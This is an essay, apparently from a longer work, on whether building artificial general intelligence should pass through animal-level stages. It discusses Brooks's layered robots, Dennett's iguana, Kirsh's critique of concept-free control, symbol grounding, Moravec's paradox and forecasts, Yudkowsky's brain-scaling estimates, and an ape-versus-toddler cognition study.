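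Adams and colleagues knew the argument that human intelligence develops in a body rich in innate abilities, so AGI might need a similar one to develop. They replied that nobody yet knew how to build such a system, and that in the meantime different groups should work on different parts at once. This is a sensible way to organise research, but it doesn't settle whether AGI needs such a body.

To measure progress, they also drew up 14 broad areas of competence, such as memory, planning and social interaction. They wrote that a system which did well on tasks covering half of the areas, in several scenarios, would represent very substantial progress, and that at 90% its builders could say they were almost there. Goertzel was one of the twelve authors, but he had already given a reason to doubt such figures. Goertzel and Wigmore (2011), in *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level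 AGI so hard?*, attributed the difficulty to a form of "cognitive synergy", their term for the way the parts of a mind help one another. If they were right, a system with half the parts might show much less than half the ability, and its builders could not tell from the score how close they were. This favours animal stages, though Goertzel and Wigmore were not arguing for them. A dog's mind does less than a human's but works as a whole, so a team that copied one would know that its intermediate target was achievable.

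### Nilsson's employment test

Adams and colleagues adopted Nilsson's test of paid work as a goal that everyone could accept. Nilsson proposed in 2005 to measure progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines can perform acceptably. *What is AGI?* (2013), an explainer from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), rates Nilsson's test as more demanding than Goertzel's suggestion, in which a robot enrols at a university, takes classes as humans do and earns a degree.

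Nilsson gave a sample of 22 jobs, which Foresight Institute reprinted. It includes financial examiner, geographer and marriage counsellor, but also roofer's helper, dishwasher and small engine repairer. At least eight of the 22 are mainly manual. To pass the test, Nilsson wanted to build systems that people could educate, rather than artificial animals or a separate machine for each job. These systems would start with built-in abilities that were "minimal, although extensive" and included the ability to learn, which is close to Turing's child machine.

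Later versions of the test have tended to drop the manual jobs, and with them the need for motor skill. In *How to test for artificial general intelligence*, Ng (2026) gives the candidate a computer with internet access, a web browser and Zoom. Voss now aims at any cognitive task that an educated remote worker could learn.

### Why a child rather than a dog

In 2002, Voss described the core challenge of AGI as matching the conceptual learning of "higher primates or young children", treating the two as roughly interchangeable. If they are, the choice between them is mostly practical, and there is a strong practical case for the child.

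The roadmap gives some of the reasons. Child psychologists have developed many kinds of tests, and a preschool-level system could take versions of them. In one example, Ben moves a ball to a different box while Sam is out of the room, and the agent must say where Sam will think it is. Goertzel also wrote notes on using the WPPSI, an IQ test for young children, to evaluate early systems. The known course of human development also provides milestones. A young child's ordinary activities combine perception, movement, conversation, problem-solving and imagination, so a team that aims at child-level ability has to make these work together.

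Adams and colleagues gave these reasons for choosing a child, but they did not compare a child with a dog. Psychologists also have tests for dogs, and a dog also has to combine perception with movement and social life, so the advantage of a child has to be inferred. The most likely one is that a child's tests lead towards the adult abilities the project wants, and that parents and teachers can judge many of the results without special training. Adams and colleagues gave a similar reason for using video games, which non-specialists can easily evaluate. Human performance has remained the standard. Google DeepMind's *Measuring progress toward AGI* (2026) sets out a taxonomy of human cognition for AI systems to match.

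Being able to teach a system through language is a partly stated reason for starting at the human level. The block-building task is based on the assumption that a pupil who understands speech will learn faster, and in Vygotsky's theory teachers play a large part in a child's development. But this was not offered as an argument against building animal-level systems first.

Novamente chose to build virtual pets partly because it thought people would buy them. A virtual pet can be worth having long before it can hold a conversation, so the business case favoured animal-like systems, at least in the short run. Some funders may have preferred to pay for a childlike system, since it might develop into one that could do useful work.

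### What became of the systems

Novamente had a working demonstration of a virtual pet by March 2008, when Kurzweil Library's *Virtual pets can learn just like babies* (2008) reported plans to release it later that year. Meanwhile Goertzel, who had been debating whether to publish some of the company's code, started OpenCog, an open-source project that other researchers could build on. The news article *OpenCog* reported that the project's first experiments used the software to control agents in virtual worlds and to interpret ordinary language.

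The toddler remained a plan. Goertzel had told Nason in 2007 that a technological singularity, in which machines smarter than people rapidly accelerate progress, was "not an absurdity" by 2015 and should be achievable by 2020 if people concentrated on it. In 2014, Goertzel, Pennachin and Geisweiller's *Engineering General Intelligence, Part 1* was still outlining a theory of AGI and a practical roadmap through embodied learning. Without a toddler developed from the pets to compare with one built from scratch, there is no way to tell from this project whether an animal stage helps.

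Voss's project has lasted longer. In *The Secret is Out*, Voss writes that a prototype gave several impressive demonstrations around 2019, after which the company turned to call centres and added many hand-written rules for language and business. He calls this stepping into "the Narrow AI Trap (with eyes wide open)". Voss and Jovanović describe the trap as the habit of using the programmer's intelligence to solve a problem when the aim was to put the intelligence into the machine. The commercial version earned more than $100 million. In late 2024 Voss returned to AGI, removed the hand-written rules and restored vision and other senses.

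His latest plan, from about a year later, keeps the heading "The Direct Path to AGI" but changes the starting point. The team now teaches the system like a child, following human development from age three. About half of its 12 members are "AI psychologists", who write lessons for each age and test what the system has understood. The team has brought the system to roughly the language and reasoning of a three- to four-year-old in less than ten person-years, and is now working on age five. With about 50 more people, Voss expects to reach his adult-level goal in 18 to 24 months.

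Voss called language a sideshow in 2002, but now puts it near the beginning. He does not explain the change. He may regard the animal level as finished, or years of building products that talk to customers may have made language the natural place to start. Three is a late age to begin, because a child that old can already walk, find hidden objects and hold a simple conversation. Voss's system must either get equivalent abilities from its design or do without them.

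## Whether human-level thought needs animal abilities underneath

When Brooks was still building robot insects, he thought that no machine could do without the abilities animals have. Bryson recalls that Brooks was famous for the idea that researchers who could not understand insect intelligence had no hope of building human intelligence.

The claim that animal abilities come first can mean that evolution built them first, which nobody in this debate disputes. It can also mean that engineers have to build them, or at least learn from them, before they can make progress on human thought. A third meaning is that a finished human-level mind must contain them. Aiming directly at human-level thought conflicts only with the second meaning, unless the design also lacks perception or movement, which would conflict with the third.

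### How Brooks's layers worked

The earlier mobile robots that Brooks described in 1991, such as Shakey at the research institute SRI in the late 1960s, worked in a fixed sequence. They sensed their surroundings and built a model of them, planned a path through the model, and then moved. They were extremely slow, even with the most powerful computers available, and worked only in prepared surroundings that hardly changed. One of them, the Stanford Cart, misjudged its position because the shadows moved with the sun. Nobody extended any of these robots to a changing world, although their builders seem to have assumed that they could do so after solving the static case.

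Brooks did without the model and the planner. Each layer of his control program, which he called a subsumption architecture, connected sensing to action on its own. Brooks (1990), in *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, explained how this worked in Allen, his group's first robot, which sensed distances by sonar. Allen had three layers:

1. The lowest layer avoided obstacles. It treated every sonar echo as a push away from whatever had reflected it. The push weakened with the square of the distance, so a wall one metre away pushed four times as hard as a wall two metres away. The layer added up all the pushes, taking their directions into account, and if the total was strong enough the robot moved that way. A separate reflex stopped the robot if it was moving forward and something was right in front of it. With only this layer running, Allen sat in the middle of a room until somebody came near, then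 scurried away without hitting anything.
2. The next layer made Allen wander. About every ten seconds it picked a random direction, combined it with the pushes from obstacles, and sent the result to the motors in place of the lower layer's command.
3. The top layer gave Allen somewhere to go. It used the sonar to find a distant place and replaced the random direction with a heading towards it. Obstacles still pushed the robot off course, so this layer kept track of how far the robot had actually travelled, and in which direction, and corrected the heading.

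A higher layer took control through a mechanism Brooks called suppression. When it sent a message along a lower layer's wire, that message replaced the lower layer's own messages, but only for about 0.08 seconds in most of the robots. The higher layer had to keep sending messages to keep control. If it stopped, the robot went back to wandering or avoiding things.

None of this takes much computing. Brooks's group built two toy cars, Tom and Jerry, whose three layers fit on a single chip with 256 logic gates. The top layer made the cars chase moving objects, and the stopping reflex kept them from hitting what they chased. As a result, the cars followed objects at a short distance, although nobody had programmed them to keep one.

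### Why Brooks wanted a complete creature at every stage

One of Brooks's reasons was that researchers who test only part of a mind tend to do the hard work themselves without noticing. His example was a standard AI puzzle in which a monkey has to reach some bananas. The programmer has already described the world in terms of boxes, bananas and what is above what, which is just what the program needs to plan the climb. Deciding whether the bananas were rotten would require quite a different description. A robot has to extract what it needs from its own sensors, so Brooks argued that its designer must make everything explicit, and that every shortcut shows in the robot's performance.

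His group could also test each layer as soon as they added it, whereas a classical AI team must combine many modules, such as vision and planning, before the system does anything visible.

Brooks also suggested in 1991 that animals share much of the machinery that human thought depends on, so studying it in animals might narrow down how human thought could be organised. But he warned against copying biology too closely. Evolution adapted brains from earlier brains that already worked, and they probably contain leftovers, as digestive systems and skeletons do. An engineer who reproduced those leftovers would waste effort.

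These arguments support the claim about engineers, and they are good reasons to test ideas on a whole machine with real sensors in a changing world, but they do not show that the machine has to be modeled on an animal. Cog had real sensors and dealt with real people, so in principle a humanoid could expose a designer's shortcuts as well as an artificial iguana could. The iguana would be simpler, and its failures might be easier to trace, but that makes it convenient for the engineer, not necessary.

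Brooks went further, writing that problem solving, language, expert knowledge and reason are "all rather simple once the essence of being and reacting are available". By "the essence of being and reacting" he meant the ability to move around in a changing world and sense it well enough to survive and reproduce. His main evidence was that this ability took far longer to evolve than anything specifically human.

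Brooks also considered the opposite reading of the same history. Progress might have sped up because evolution had finally arrived at symbols, in which case researchers could start with symbols and skip the slow part. He replied that robots based on symbols performed worse than his own, because symbols designed without regard to a robot's sensors and motors will not match them. The comparison was reasonable evidence about how to build a robot that gets around a room, but it was not evidence that reasoning is simple, since none of his robots had gone on to reason.

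### Dennett's iguana

Before Brooks built Allen, Dennett (1978) had suggested in a two-page commentary, *Why Not the Whole Iguana?*, modelling a whole simple creature instead of a fragment of human thought, such as playing chess or answering questions about a table of blocks.

The case for modeling a whole creature is much the same as the case against the monkey-and-bananas problem. Someone who models only a fragment can choose the input and the standard for a good result to suit the program. In a whole creature, each part has to work with whatever the other parts supply. Dennett's later writings on toads and robots add two considerations.

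In *Eliminate the Middletoad!*, Dennett (1987) drew an argument about modules from Jörg-Peter Ewert's research on how a toad's brain controls the catching of prey. In Ewert's model, one type of cell fires when there is prey off to one side, and another fires when something moves anywhere in view. When both fire together, the toad turns. No part of the toad's brain interprets these signals. The first signal means "prey" because of what the whole toad, with its particular wiring and way of life, normally does next. Dennett thought it was a mistake to look for an inner module that does the understanding, because the intelligence is spread through the whole system.

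If Dennett is right, an engineer who builds only the toad's prey detector has not captured even part of what the toad understands. That counts against building animal abilities one module at a time, whether the goal is a whole animal or a human-level mind. Building some whole animals would also teach researchers little. Toads will strike at dummy prey indefinitely without noticing that they are being fooled, so a laboratory could build a perfect artificial toad and still learn nothing about how a mind notices a trick.

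Dennett (1995), in *Cog as a Thought Experiment*, took another reason to build simple creatures from the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg. Predicting how a machine you built will behave is much easier than working out what is inside an unfamiliar machine by watching it. Researchers can therefore use simple artificial creatures to look for the minimum that perception or action requires. Dennett compared these robots to philosophers' thought experiments, with the advantage that a robot can surprise its inventor. He noted that when the results came out wrong, the researchers adjusted the robots until the robots demonstrated the intended point. He thought this was a shrewd way to explore, but it makes the demonstrations weak as tests.

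Researchers later disagreed about whether such a creature should resemble a real one. Barbara Webb, who builds robots to study insects, argued in 2009 that a model is useful to biology only if it models an actual animal. Noble and de Pinedo replied in *Iguana modelling is not the only game in town* that abstract models can be valuable too. They conceded that they could see why Webb objected if Dennett had meant "let's just make something up".

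In *Never Mind the Iguana, What About the Tortoise?*, Husbands defended invented creatures with the example of the robot "tortoises" that Grey Walter described in 1950. Each had two artificial neurons, a light sensor and a touch sensor, and didn't represent any particular animal. Two tortoises together produced surprisingly intricate behaviour, which showed that such behaviour doesn't require a great many neurons, although most scientists at the time thought it did.

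A working machine can show that something is unnecessary, but not that it is necessary. If a team built an iguana, then an ape, then a human-level system, it would show that the route through animals works, but another team could still find a shorter one. If an invented creature is enough, engineers don't have to build any particular animal on evolution's path. Dennett's proposal therefore supports learning from whole, simple creatures first, but not working up through a reptile, a dog and an ape. His later work on Cog was consistent with this.

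### Where control without concepts runs out

The cognitive scientist David Kirsh wrote a reply to Brooks in 1987, *Today the earwig, tomorrow man* (Kirsh, 1991). He took Brooks to be claiming that about 97% of human activity needs no concepts. Kirsh agreed that a startling amount of intelligent activity needs none, but thought 97% was much too high.

He used "concept" to mean more than a signal that responds to something. A creature with the concept "red" can pick out what a red apple and red paint have in common and consider that another object might be red. It can also combine "red" with its other concepts, including in thoughts about things that have not happened.

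Kirsh used a jigsaw puzzle to show how much a creature might do without concepts. A player with a well-trained eye can tell whether a piece fits by looking at the loose pieces and the part already assembled. A correct placement never spoils a later one, so the player doesn't need to plan. Making tea for guests, by contrast, requires remembering, counting and anticipating, because the tea-maker can't see everything that matters. The number of cups depends on people who may be in another room, and how to arrange the tray depends on what is still to go on it and how far somebody has to carry it.

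Kirsh then argued that concepts, and internal representations more generally, help with perception, learning and control.

His main example for perception is a robot that takes a wrong turn and has to retrace its steps. On the way back it sees every landmark from the other side, so pictures stored on the way out will not match. It needs a record of each landmark that does not depend on where it was standing. Of the three arguments, this one gives the weakest support for concepts in particular. Kirsh pointed out that animals can tell by scent whether they have been somewhere before. A robot could also store a three-dimensional model of each landmark's shape, which he did not count as a concept.

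On learning, Kirsh imagined a robot that picks up Coke cans by looking for a streak of red and a shiny, round surface. A coffee cup may have neither, so the robot's skill with cans doesn't help it with cups. Its designers could add a layer for cups, then another for flyswatters, and so on for each new object. A robot that represented objects more abstractly could recognise that a can and a cup are alike in the ways that matter for grasping. Kirsh was criticising detectors that engineers had tuned by hand. A system that learned its own general features from thousands of objects might get from cans to cups without having concepts in his demanding sense. His argument is therefore strong against Brooks's robots but weaker against other machines without concepts.

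His strongest example is control. Suppose a household robot has to choose a midnight snack. Its designer could treat each want as a charge that builds up until something satisfies it, and let the strongest charge decide. This works if the robot only has to choose between eating and drinking, but it fails once the robot has to consider taste, appearance and diet together, or turn down a poor breakfast for the sake of a good lunch that is not yet in front of it. The robot has to represent wants like these before it can weigh them against one another.

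Kirsh's other example of control is a man repairing a radio. When the usual adjustments fail, he uses his knowledge of radios to work out what might be causing the fault. A robot that responds to failure by trying a simpler behaviour has only a few things to try, and none of them depends on why the last one failed.

One compromise is to put a reasoning system on top of Brooks's layers, so that the layers steer the robot while the reasoning system plans. Researchers had begun to build such hybrids by 1991. Brooks thought they performed a little better but only postponed the reasoning system's limitations. That may have been a fair criticism of those hybrids, but it does not explain how a robot with layers alone would repair a radio.

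Dennett took a position between the two. In 1995 he told the robot builders that they underestimated how much a creature gains by representing what it is doing. He suspected that babbling and half-understood talk help infants to label their own internal representations and then manipulate them. Until then, the representations are confined to an architecture that suits insects, simple animals and human infants, but not adult thought. He admitted that part of this was contentious. Unlike the builders of hybrids, he wanted these abilities to grow out of the layers below, and he said adding a separate logic module at the top was the last thing Cog's team would do.

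### Dogs and apes after Kirsh's critique

Kirsh doubted that building insects was the best route to human thought, but this does not justify the direct plan, because a staged plan also includes animals with far more complex minds. He wrote that praying mantises certainly have no concepts, that dogs may have elements of them, and that chimpanzees certainly have them. If dogs do have them, building an artificial dog would require solving part of the problem he described, and building an artificial ape would require solving more of it. His critique implies that Brooks's method of adding layers would have stopped working somewhere between the insect and the ape.

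The same reasoning applies to a child. Kirsh thought that newborns largely lack concepts but soon acquire them, so a project that starts with an artificial infant has to make the same transition. His critique therefore favors neither the dog nor the child as a starting point. The choice depends on whether concepts are easier to study in a creature that has no language.

Leaving out grammar and conversation might help a team trying to reproduce a dog's abilities, but Kirsh described what the team would lose. He wrote that it is very hard to draw somebody's attention to an abstract feature, such as the bluntness of a pin, without words. Words also let people store precise information and pass it on, and culture transmits it much faster than genes do. He suggested that this might explain why the higher mental skills developed so quickly compared with motor skills.

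Brooks inferred from the late, rapid appearance of reasoning that it must be fairly simple. Kirsh's rival explanation is that reasoning could have appeared rapidly because people were able to teach one another, no matter how hard it would be for an engineer to build. If so, an artificial dog would lack the ability that did most to speed up the appearance of reasoning.

Kirsh thought that a mind with concepts would still need animal abilities. He wrote that complicated human activities all rest on reliable control systems, and that once somebody has laid out the tea things, systems like those in Brooks's robots may take over the pouring and stirring. So he and Brooks agreed that a household robot's finished mind must contain animal abilities, but disagreed about how much else it must contain.

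### The grounding problem

It is less obvious that a machine needs animal abilities if it only converses and has no physical tasks. Brooks thought it still did. Under his physical grounding hypothesis, an intelligent system's representations must be grounded in the physical world, which requires sensors and some means of acting. He added that typed input and output were "no longer of interest", because they are not grounded. If he was right, Turing's proposal to teach a child machine without worrying about its eyes and legs would not work, at least not through typed text alone.

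The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named this difficulty the symbol grounding problem in 1990. He asked readers to imagine learning Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every definition leads to more characters the learner cannot read, and never to the things they stand for. A computer that manipulates symbols according to their shapes seems to be in the same position. Its symbols mean something to the people who use it, but it is hard to see how they could mean anything to the computer.

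Harnad's solution was to connect some basic symbols to categories that a system learns through its senses, and to build the other symbols from those. A system that can recognise horses and stripes by sight could be told that a zebra is a horse with stripes, and could then identify the first zebra it sees. This supports the claim that a finished mind needs some perceptual connection to the world. It does not settle which senses are needed or how many words must be connected directly. It also has no bearing on whether engineers should build an animal first, because an artificial child with a camera could meet Harnad's requirement as well as an artificial dog could.

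A defender of language models can reply that a dictionary is a poor comparison, because these models learn from text written by people with bodies, and much of it describes what those people saw, did and felt. Somebody who read enough travel diaries could draw a rough map of a country they had never visited, because the diaries would record which towns lay a day's walk apart. Similarly, a reader who had never seen a cup could learn that cups hold liquid, often have handles and break when dropped. A model could therefore learn from text some of the structure that perception would otherwise supply.

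A sceptic can object that learning how words relate to one another is not enough to establish what they refer to, because the same pattern of relations might fit more than one set of things. The best reply is that the words in a system's training text already refer to particular things because the people who wrote it had encountered them. People often rely on this, for example when they talk about zebras after only reading about them. But those people have seen other animals, so the example does not quite show that a system with no senses could do the same.

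Dennett held that a signal in a toad's brain gets its meaning from its role in how the whole toad copes with its world. By that standard, the meaning of a language model's internal states depends on what the whole system can do with them. If it uses them to answer questions, write programs and correct its own mistakes, they may well be meaningful for those purposes. But a text-only model's states do not guide physical actions such as picking up a cup.

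That limitation matters because people leave a lot out when they write. Discussing grasping, Kirsh observed that nobody approaches a heavy textbook the way they approach a paper container. To pick up the book, a person has to judge its centre of gravity, where to place opposing fingers and, from the look of the surface, how heavy it is likely to be. People make these judgements without words and have little reason to record them. Text is therefore likely to be a good substitute for perception in law or mathematics, where most of the subject is written down, and a poor one in manual work.

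Brooks's warning about mismatched symbols also applies to a project that begins with text and adds a body later. If he was right, the concepts the system had learned from text would fit its cameras and motors badly, and developers would have to redo much of the early work. If text carries enough of the structure of the physical world, the system should learn to use its body faster than one that starts from nothing. This matters for a project aimed at Nilsson's employment test, which includes many manual jobs, but it might not matter for one aimed only at matching an educated remote worker.

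## What evolution and animal minds suggest about the size of the steps

Brooks based his belief that reasoning is simple compared with moving about and surviving mainly on a timeline of evolution. He dated the first single-celled life to about 3.5 billion years ago and the first vertebrates to about 550 million years ago. The table lists some of his later dates, with the share of vertebrate history still to come at each point.

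| Event | Brooks's date (years ago) | Share of vertebrate history still to come |
|---|---|---|
| First reptiles | 370 million | 67% |
| First mammals | 250 million | 45% |
| First primates | 120 million | 22% |
| Immediate predecessors of the great apes | 18 million | 3.3% |
| Humans in roughly their present form | 2.5 million | 0.45% |
| Agriculture | 19,000 | 0.003% |
| Writing | Under 5,000 | Under 0.001% |

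If vertebrate history took place in one year, humans would appear on the morning of 30 December, and writing would appear less than five minutes before midnight on the 31st.

Some of these dates are loose. Palaeontologists now put the first primates much later, and 2.5 million years fits the earliest members of the genus *Homo* better than our own species, which is about 300,000 years old. But the pattern still holds with corrected dates. Even if the human line starts with *Australopithecus*, which Yudkowsky dates to about five million years ago, it covers less than 1% of vertebrate history.

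If Brooks was right, an engineer should expect to spend most of the effort on the animal part of intelligence, as evolution did, and cannot skip it. Someone who favours the direct plan can argue from the same figures that if the last step is so short, a project that has built an artificial ape has nearly finished, and gains little by making the ape a separate goal.

These readings conflict less than they seem to, because both use elapsed time to measure difficulty and both imply that most of the work was done before apes evolved. The direct planner's reading is a reason not to stop at ape-level cognition, but it doesn't explain how to build an ape's abilities without first building those of earlier animals.

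### Why a long wait is weak evidence

The time an ability took to evolve is an unreliable measure of how hard it is to build, because evolution was not searching for intelligence all along. Natural selection preserves only what helps creatures leave descendants in their present conditions, and for most animals that has meant better teeth, camouflage or resistance to disease. According to Yudkowsky, the human line accumulated clever systems that lacked general intelligence until the pieces happened to be in place, rather than evolving towards it. An ability may have taken a long time to appear because it is hard to build, or because few creatures would have benefited from it. People had carts more than 5,000 years ago, even though no animal has ever evolved wheels.

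Evolution produced different kinds of brain rather than successive versions of the human one. Macquarie University's *Five steps to a world of intelligent life* (2023), a press release on work by Andrew Barron, Marta Halina and Colin Klein, describes five major changes in how brains compute, which led to five fundamentally different types of brain, each suited to its purpose. The release suggests that engineers can still learn from the rapid thinking of bees and the coordination of jellyfish. That is a reason to study these animals, but not to build artificial versions of them in evolutionary order.

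However, evolution may have selected for intelligence to some extent. A reader of the AI researcher Katja Grace's article *Making or breaking a thinking machine* suggested that general intelligence is of little use until it is nearly human. Grace (2015) doubted this, replying that if it were true, most animals would have none and a few would have a lot, as with flight, whereas animals seem to vary along a spectrum. If she is right, the time evolution took is slightly stronger evidence about the size of the steps, though still weak.

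Yudkowsky pointed out that selection can make only limited changes in each generation, spread across all of a species' traits. A short interval is therefore better evidence of a small change in design than a long one. At 20 to 25 years per generation, 2.5 million years is roughly 100,000 to 125,000 generations. That is enough to enlarge and adjust existing parts of a brain, but probably not to build many complex new ones. So the difference in design between an ape and a human is probably small compared with what they share.

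A small difference can still be hard to find, just as the combination of a safe is hard to guess even though it is only a few digits long. An engineer with a perfect artificial ape might need only a modest change to reach human-level cognition and still spend decades looking for it.

It also matters whether an ape-level AI works like a real ape's brain. Grace was criticising the argument that AI will pass quickly through the human range because the least and most intelligent people have almost identical brains. She imagined a yard full of rocket cars, some of which barely move because their fuel tanks are broken. Repairing one takes an afternoon, but someone whose first home-made car reaches two miles an hour isn't necessarily an afternoon away from having a rocket car.

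The analogy only partly applies to chimpanzees, because a chimpanzee is not a damaged human. But a project could match a chimpanzee's test scores with a design very unlike a chimpanzee's brain. Its builders would then have no reason to think that the step from ape to human, which was small in biology, would also be small for them.

### Moravec's paradox

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, had better evidence than Brooks's timeline that animal abilities are hard to build, because he could compare how programs performed at different tasks. Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, recalled that the first electronic computers did the work of thousands of clerks. When programmed to reason, they matched a single human beginner at very narrow tasks. When connected to cameras and arms, they took hours to find and grasp a few wooden blocks, and did it unreliably.

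Tasks that people find difficult, such as long arithmetic, turned out to be easy to program, while tasks that a toddler does without effort proved very hard. This pattern is now called Moravec's paradox.

Moravec's explanation was that human ability is a poor guide to how much computation a task needs. Our ancestors depended on perception and navigation for hundreds of millions of years and became extremely good at them. Written calculation is a recent skill for which the brain is badly suited, and people use tens of billions of neurons to process about one digit a second. Early computers seemed clever at arithmetic because people are so bad at it. If those neurons were rewired as 10 billion arithmetic circuits, each doing 100 calculations a second, the brain would be a million times faster than an early computer.

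He tried to measure the gap by starting with the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, whose function scientists understand fairly well. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, set out the calculation:

- The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second.
- A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second).
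- The whole brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it takes about 100 million MIPS.

The last step assumes that the rest of the brain does as much useful work for its size as the retina does, and that programmers could imitate it just as efficiently. Moravec called this a "risky extrapolation". In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled that his estimate had risen from one million MIPS in the early 1970s to 10 million in the mid-1980s and 100 million in the 1990s.

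### A forecast from lizard to human

Moravec reached the same practical conclusion as Brooks did in his early work. In an exchange with the economist Robin Hanson (Hanson and Moravec 1998), he wrote that AI's founders had made a "giant mistake" in hoping to reach full intelligence by copying only the conscious surface of human thought. He proposed instead to build robots in four generations, following the evolution of the brain.

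| Generation | Computing power (MIPS) | What the robot could do |
|---|---|---|
| Lizard | 5,000 | Almost any simple chore, but only as programmed |
| Mouse | 100,000 | Improve slowly through reward and punishment |
| Monkey | 5 million | Learn quickly by rehearsing actions in a simulated world |
| Human | 100 million | Reason abstractly and generalise |

Moravec thought this order had two advantages. First, evolution had produced intelligence through a series of viable creatures, so engineers could proceed the same way without great theoretical insight. Second, each generation of robots would be worth buying. Sales of vacuum cleaners that could navigate a house would fund the development of cleverer machines with arms, and sales of those would fund the next generation. Abstract reasoning would come last, when engineers joined a reasoning program to the monkey robot's simulation, which would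 connect the program's symbols to real things.

He expected the lizard robot by perhaps 2010. In 2000 he gave no dates for the other three robots, but he thought two or three more decades of progress would give ordinary computers the power of a human brain. In 2004 he expected a $1,000 machine to have that much power by about 2030.

The hardware forecast held up well. By the early 2020s, shops were selling graphics cards for under $2,000 that could perform more than 100 trillion simple operations a second, which is roughly Moravec's figure for the brain. (These operations are not quite the same as his instructions, but his estimate was never precise enough for this to matter much.)

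Robots fell behind Moravec's schedule: in 2010, nobody was selling a machine that could do almost any simple chore, although ordinary desktop computers had far more than 5,000 MIPS. Robot vacuum cleaners became popular, as he had predicted, but they did not quickly lead to general household robots. Computing power was therefore not the only thing missing at the lizard stage. There was already a hint of this in the early 2000s, when several supercomputers had passed his mid-1980s estimate of the human brain's computing power but none ran anything like a human mind.

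The abilities also arrived in a different order from the one Moravec planned. Language models could write essays and working computer programs before any robot could do most of the chores in an ordinary home. This fits Moravec's paradox well, since the physical skills proved harder, but it conflicts with the plan he based on the paradox, in which machines had to match the abilities of a lizard, a mouse and a monkey before they could reason abstractly. A project does not have to build physical skills first just because they are hard to build.

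### Yudkowsky's 3.9 years

Yudkowsky used brain size in 2002 to argue that the step from ape to human was small. He wrote that over the five million years from *Australopithecus* to modern humans, the volume of the skull tripled relative to body size. The prefrontal cortex, a region important for planning, also became twice as large as expected for a primate with a brain our size. Multiplying the two gives a sixfold increase in prefrontal capacity.

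Computing power was then doubling about every 18 months. A sixfold increase takes log₂ 6 ≈ 2.6 doublings, or about 2.6 × 1.5 = 3.9 years. By this measure, an increase that took evolution five million years takes computers about four years.

Researchers have since disputed whether the human prefrontal cortex is unusually large for a primate. If it is not, the increase is threefold and the wait falls to about 2.4 years, which slightly strengthens Yudkowsky's argument. He also noted that a project with promising results might not need to wait, because it could raise money and buy hundreds of times as much computing power.

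The calculation's weak point is software. It shows how long hardware would take to improve from ape level to human level, but an ape-level program must also be able to use six times the hardware to think at a human level. Brains may have been able to do this, but a program might not be, since many programs only produce the same answers sooner when given more computing power. Yudkowsky granted that intelligence is "more software than hardware" but still called the comparison impressive. It is impressive as a statement about hardware, but it doesn't show that anyone who built an artificial ape in 2002 would have had an artificial human by 2006.

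Yudkowsky later became much more critical of such comparisons. In a 2021 conversation with Ngo, he rejected attempts to estimate how much computing AGI needs from how much the brain does. His example was electricity. People know in detail how brains and computers use energy, and the amounts are so different that nobody would predict one from the other. He thought anyone who knew how AGI worked would see that the same was true of computation.

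### More neurons or different ones

Other measures of the brain give ratios similar to the sixfold figure. Moravec credited early apes with about 20 billion neurons and humans with about 100 billion, a fivefold difference. More recent counts put the human brain at about 86 billion neurons, and estimates for chimpanzees are around 28 billion, about a third as many. Scientific American's *The Emergence of Intelligence* compares the area of the cortex, the brain's outer layer. Flattened out, a human's would cover four sheets of typing paper, a chimpanzee's one sheet, a monkey's a postcard and a rat's a stamp. On all these measures, the human brain is three to six times an ape's, or about two doublings. By Moravec's figures, the increase from the earliest vertebrates, with perhaps 100,000 neurons, to humans was about 20 doublings.

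Primate brains also gain less mass than rodent brains for the same proportional increase in neurons. In *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, the researcher Carl Shulman cites measurements by the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel. Among rodents, brain mass grows with the number of neurons to the power of 1.6, so a brain with ten times the neurons weighs about 40 times as much. Among primates the power is 1.1, so a tenfold increase makes the brain only about 13 times as heavy. Shulman takes this as some evidence that primates gained from better hardware and not only from better software.

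If he is right, monkeys differ from rats partly in how well they pack neurons into a skull. Engineers can add processors to a mouse-level system without having to fit them into a skull or keep them light enough for an animal to carry, so the gap between a mouse and an ape may be smaller for machines than it is in biology.

Size may not be the whole explanation, though. *The Emergence of Intelligence* argues that human intelligence came mainly from the refinement of some specialised ability, such as language. It says that people had looked like us for about 150,000 years before they began to act like us, perhaps 50,000 years ago. Many archaeologists now think the change was more gradual. But if brains of modern size existed for so long before modern behaviour did, a sixfold increase in hardware was not sufficient by itself, and a project that scaled up an artificial ape might not reach human-level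 cognition.

### Apes and toddlers

Brain measurements cannot show which abilities changed. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested abilities directly by giving the same tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The children had been talking for about a year but could not read and had not started school.

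Herrmann and colleagues compared two explanations of human intelligence. If humans simply have more general intelligence, children should beat apes by about the same margin at everything. The other explanation, which they called the cultural intelligence hypothesis, is that humans have a special talent for learning from other people, which comes first and later gives them most of their other advantages. It predicts that young children should be far ahead of apes at social tasks but not at physical ones.

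The 16 tasks took each participant three to five hours in total. In the physical ones, participants had to keep track of hidden rewards, compare quantities, or use a stick to reach something. In the social ones, they had to copy a solution they had just seen, follow someone's gaze, or work out what a person was trying to do.

| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical tasks correct | About 68% | About 68% | About 59% |
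| Social tasks correct | About 74% | 33–36% | 33–36% |

Children and chimpanzees tied on the physical tasks overall but differed on individual ones. Children were better at finding objects that somebody had moved out of sight and at three tasks about causes. Chimpanzees were better at following rewards that changed places, adding quantities and using the stick. The children did better at five of the six social tasks.

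The result fits the cultural hypothesis well, but the social comparison was not entirely fair. The children had a human tester and a parent in the room, while the apes had to interpret the gestures of another species, in some cases through a mesh panel. Some primatologists objected to the study for such reasons. Herrmann and colleagues had reduced the problem by choosing apes that had grown up in close contact with human carers, but this did not put the apes in the same position as the children. The physical result is harder to dismiss, because the apes matched the children despite any such disadvantage. However, the chimpanzees were ten years old on average, so most of them had had much longer to learn than the children.

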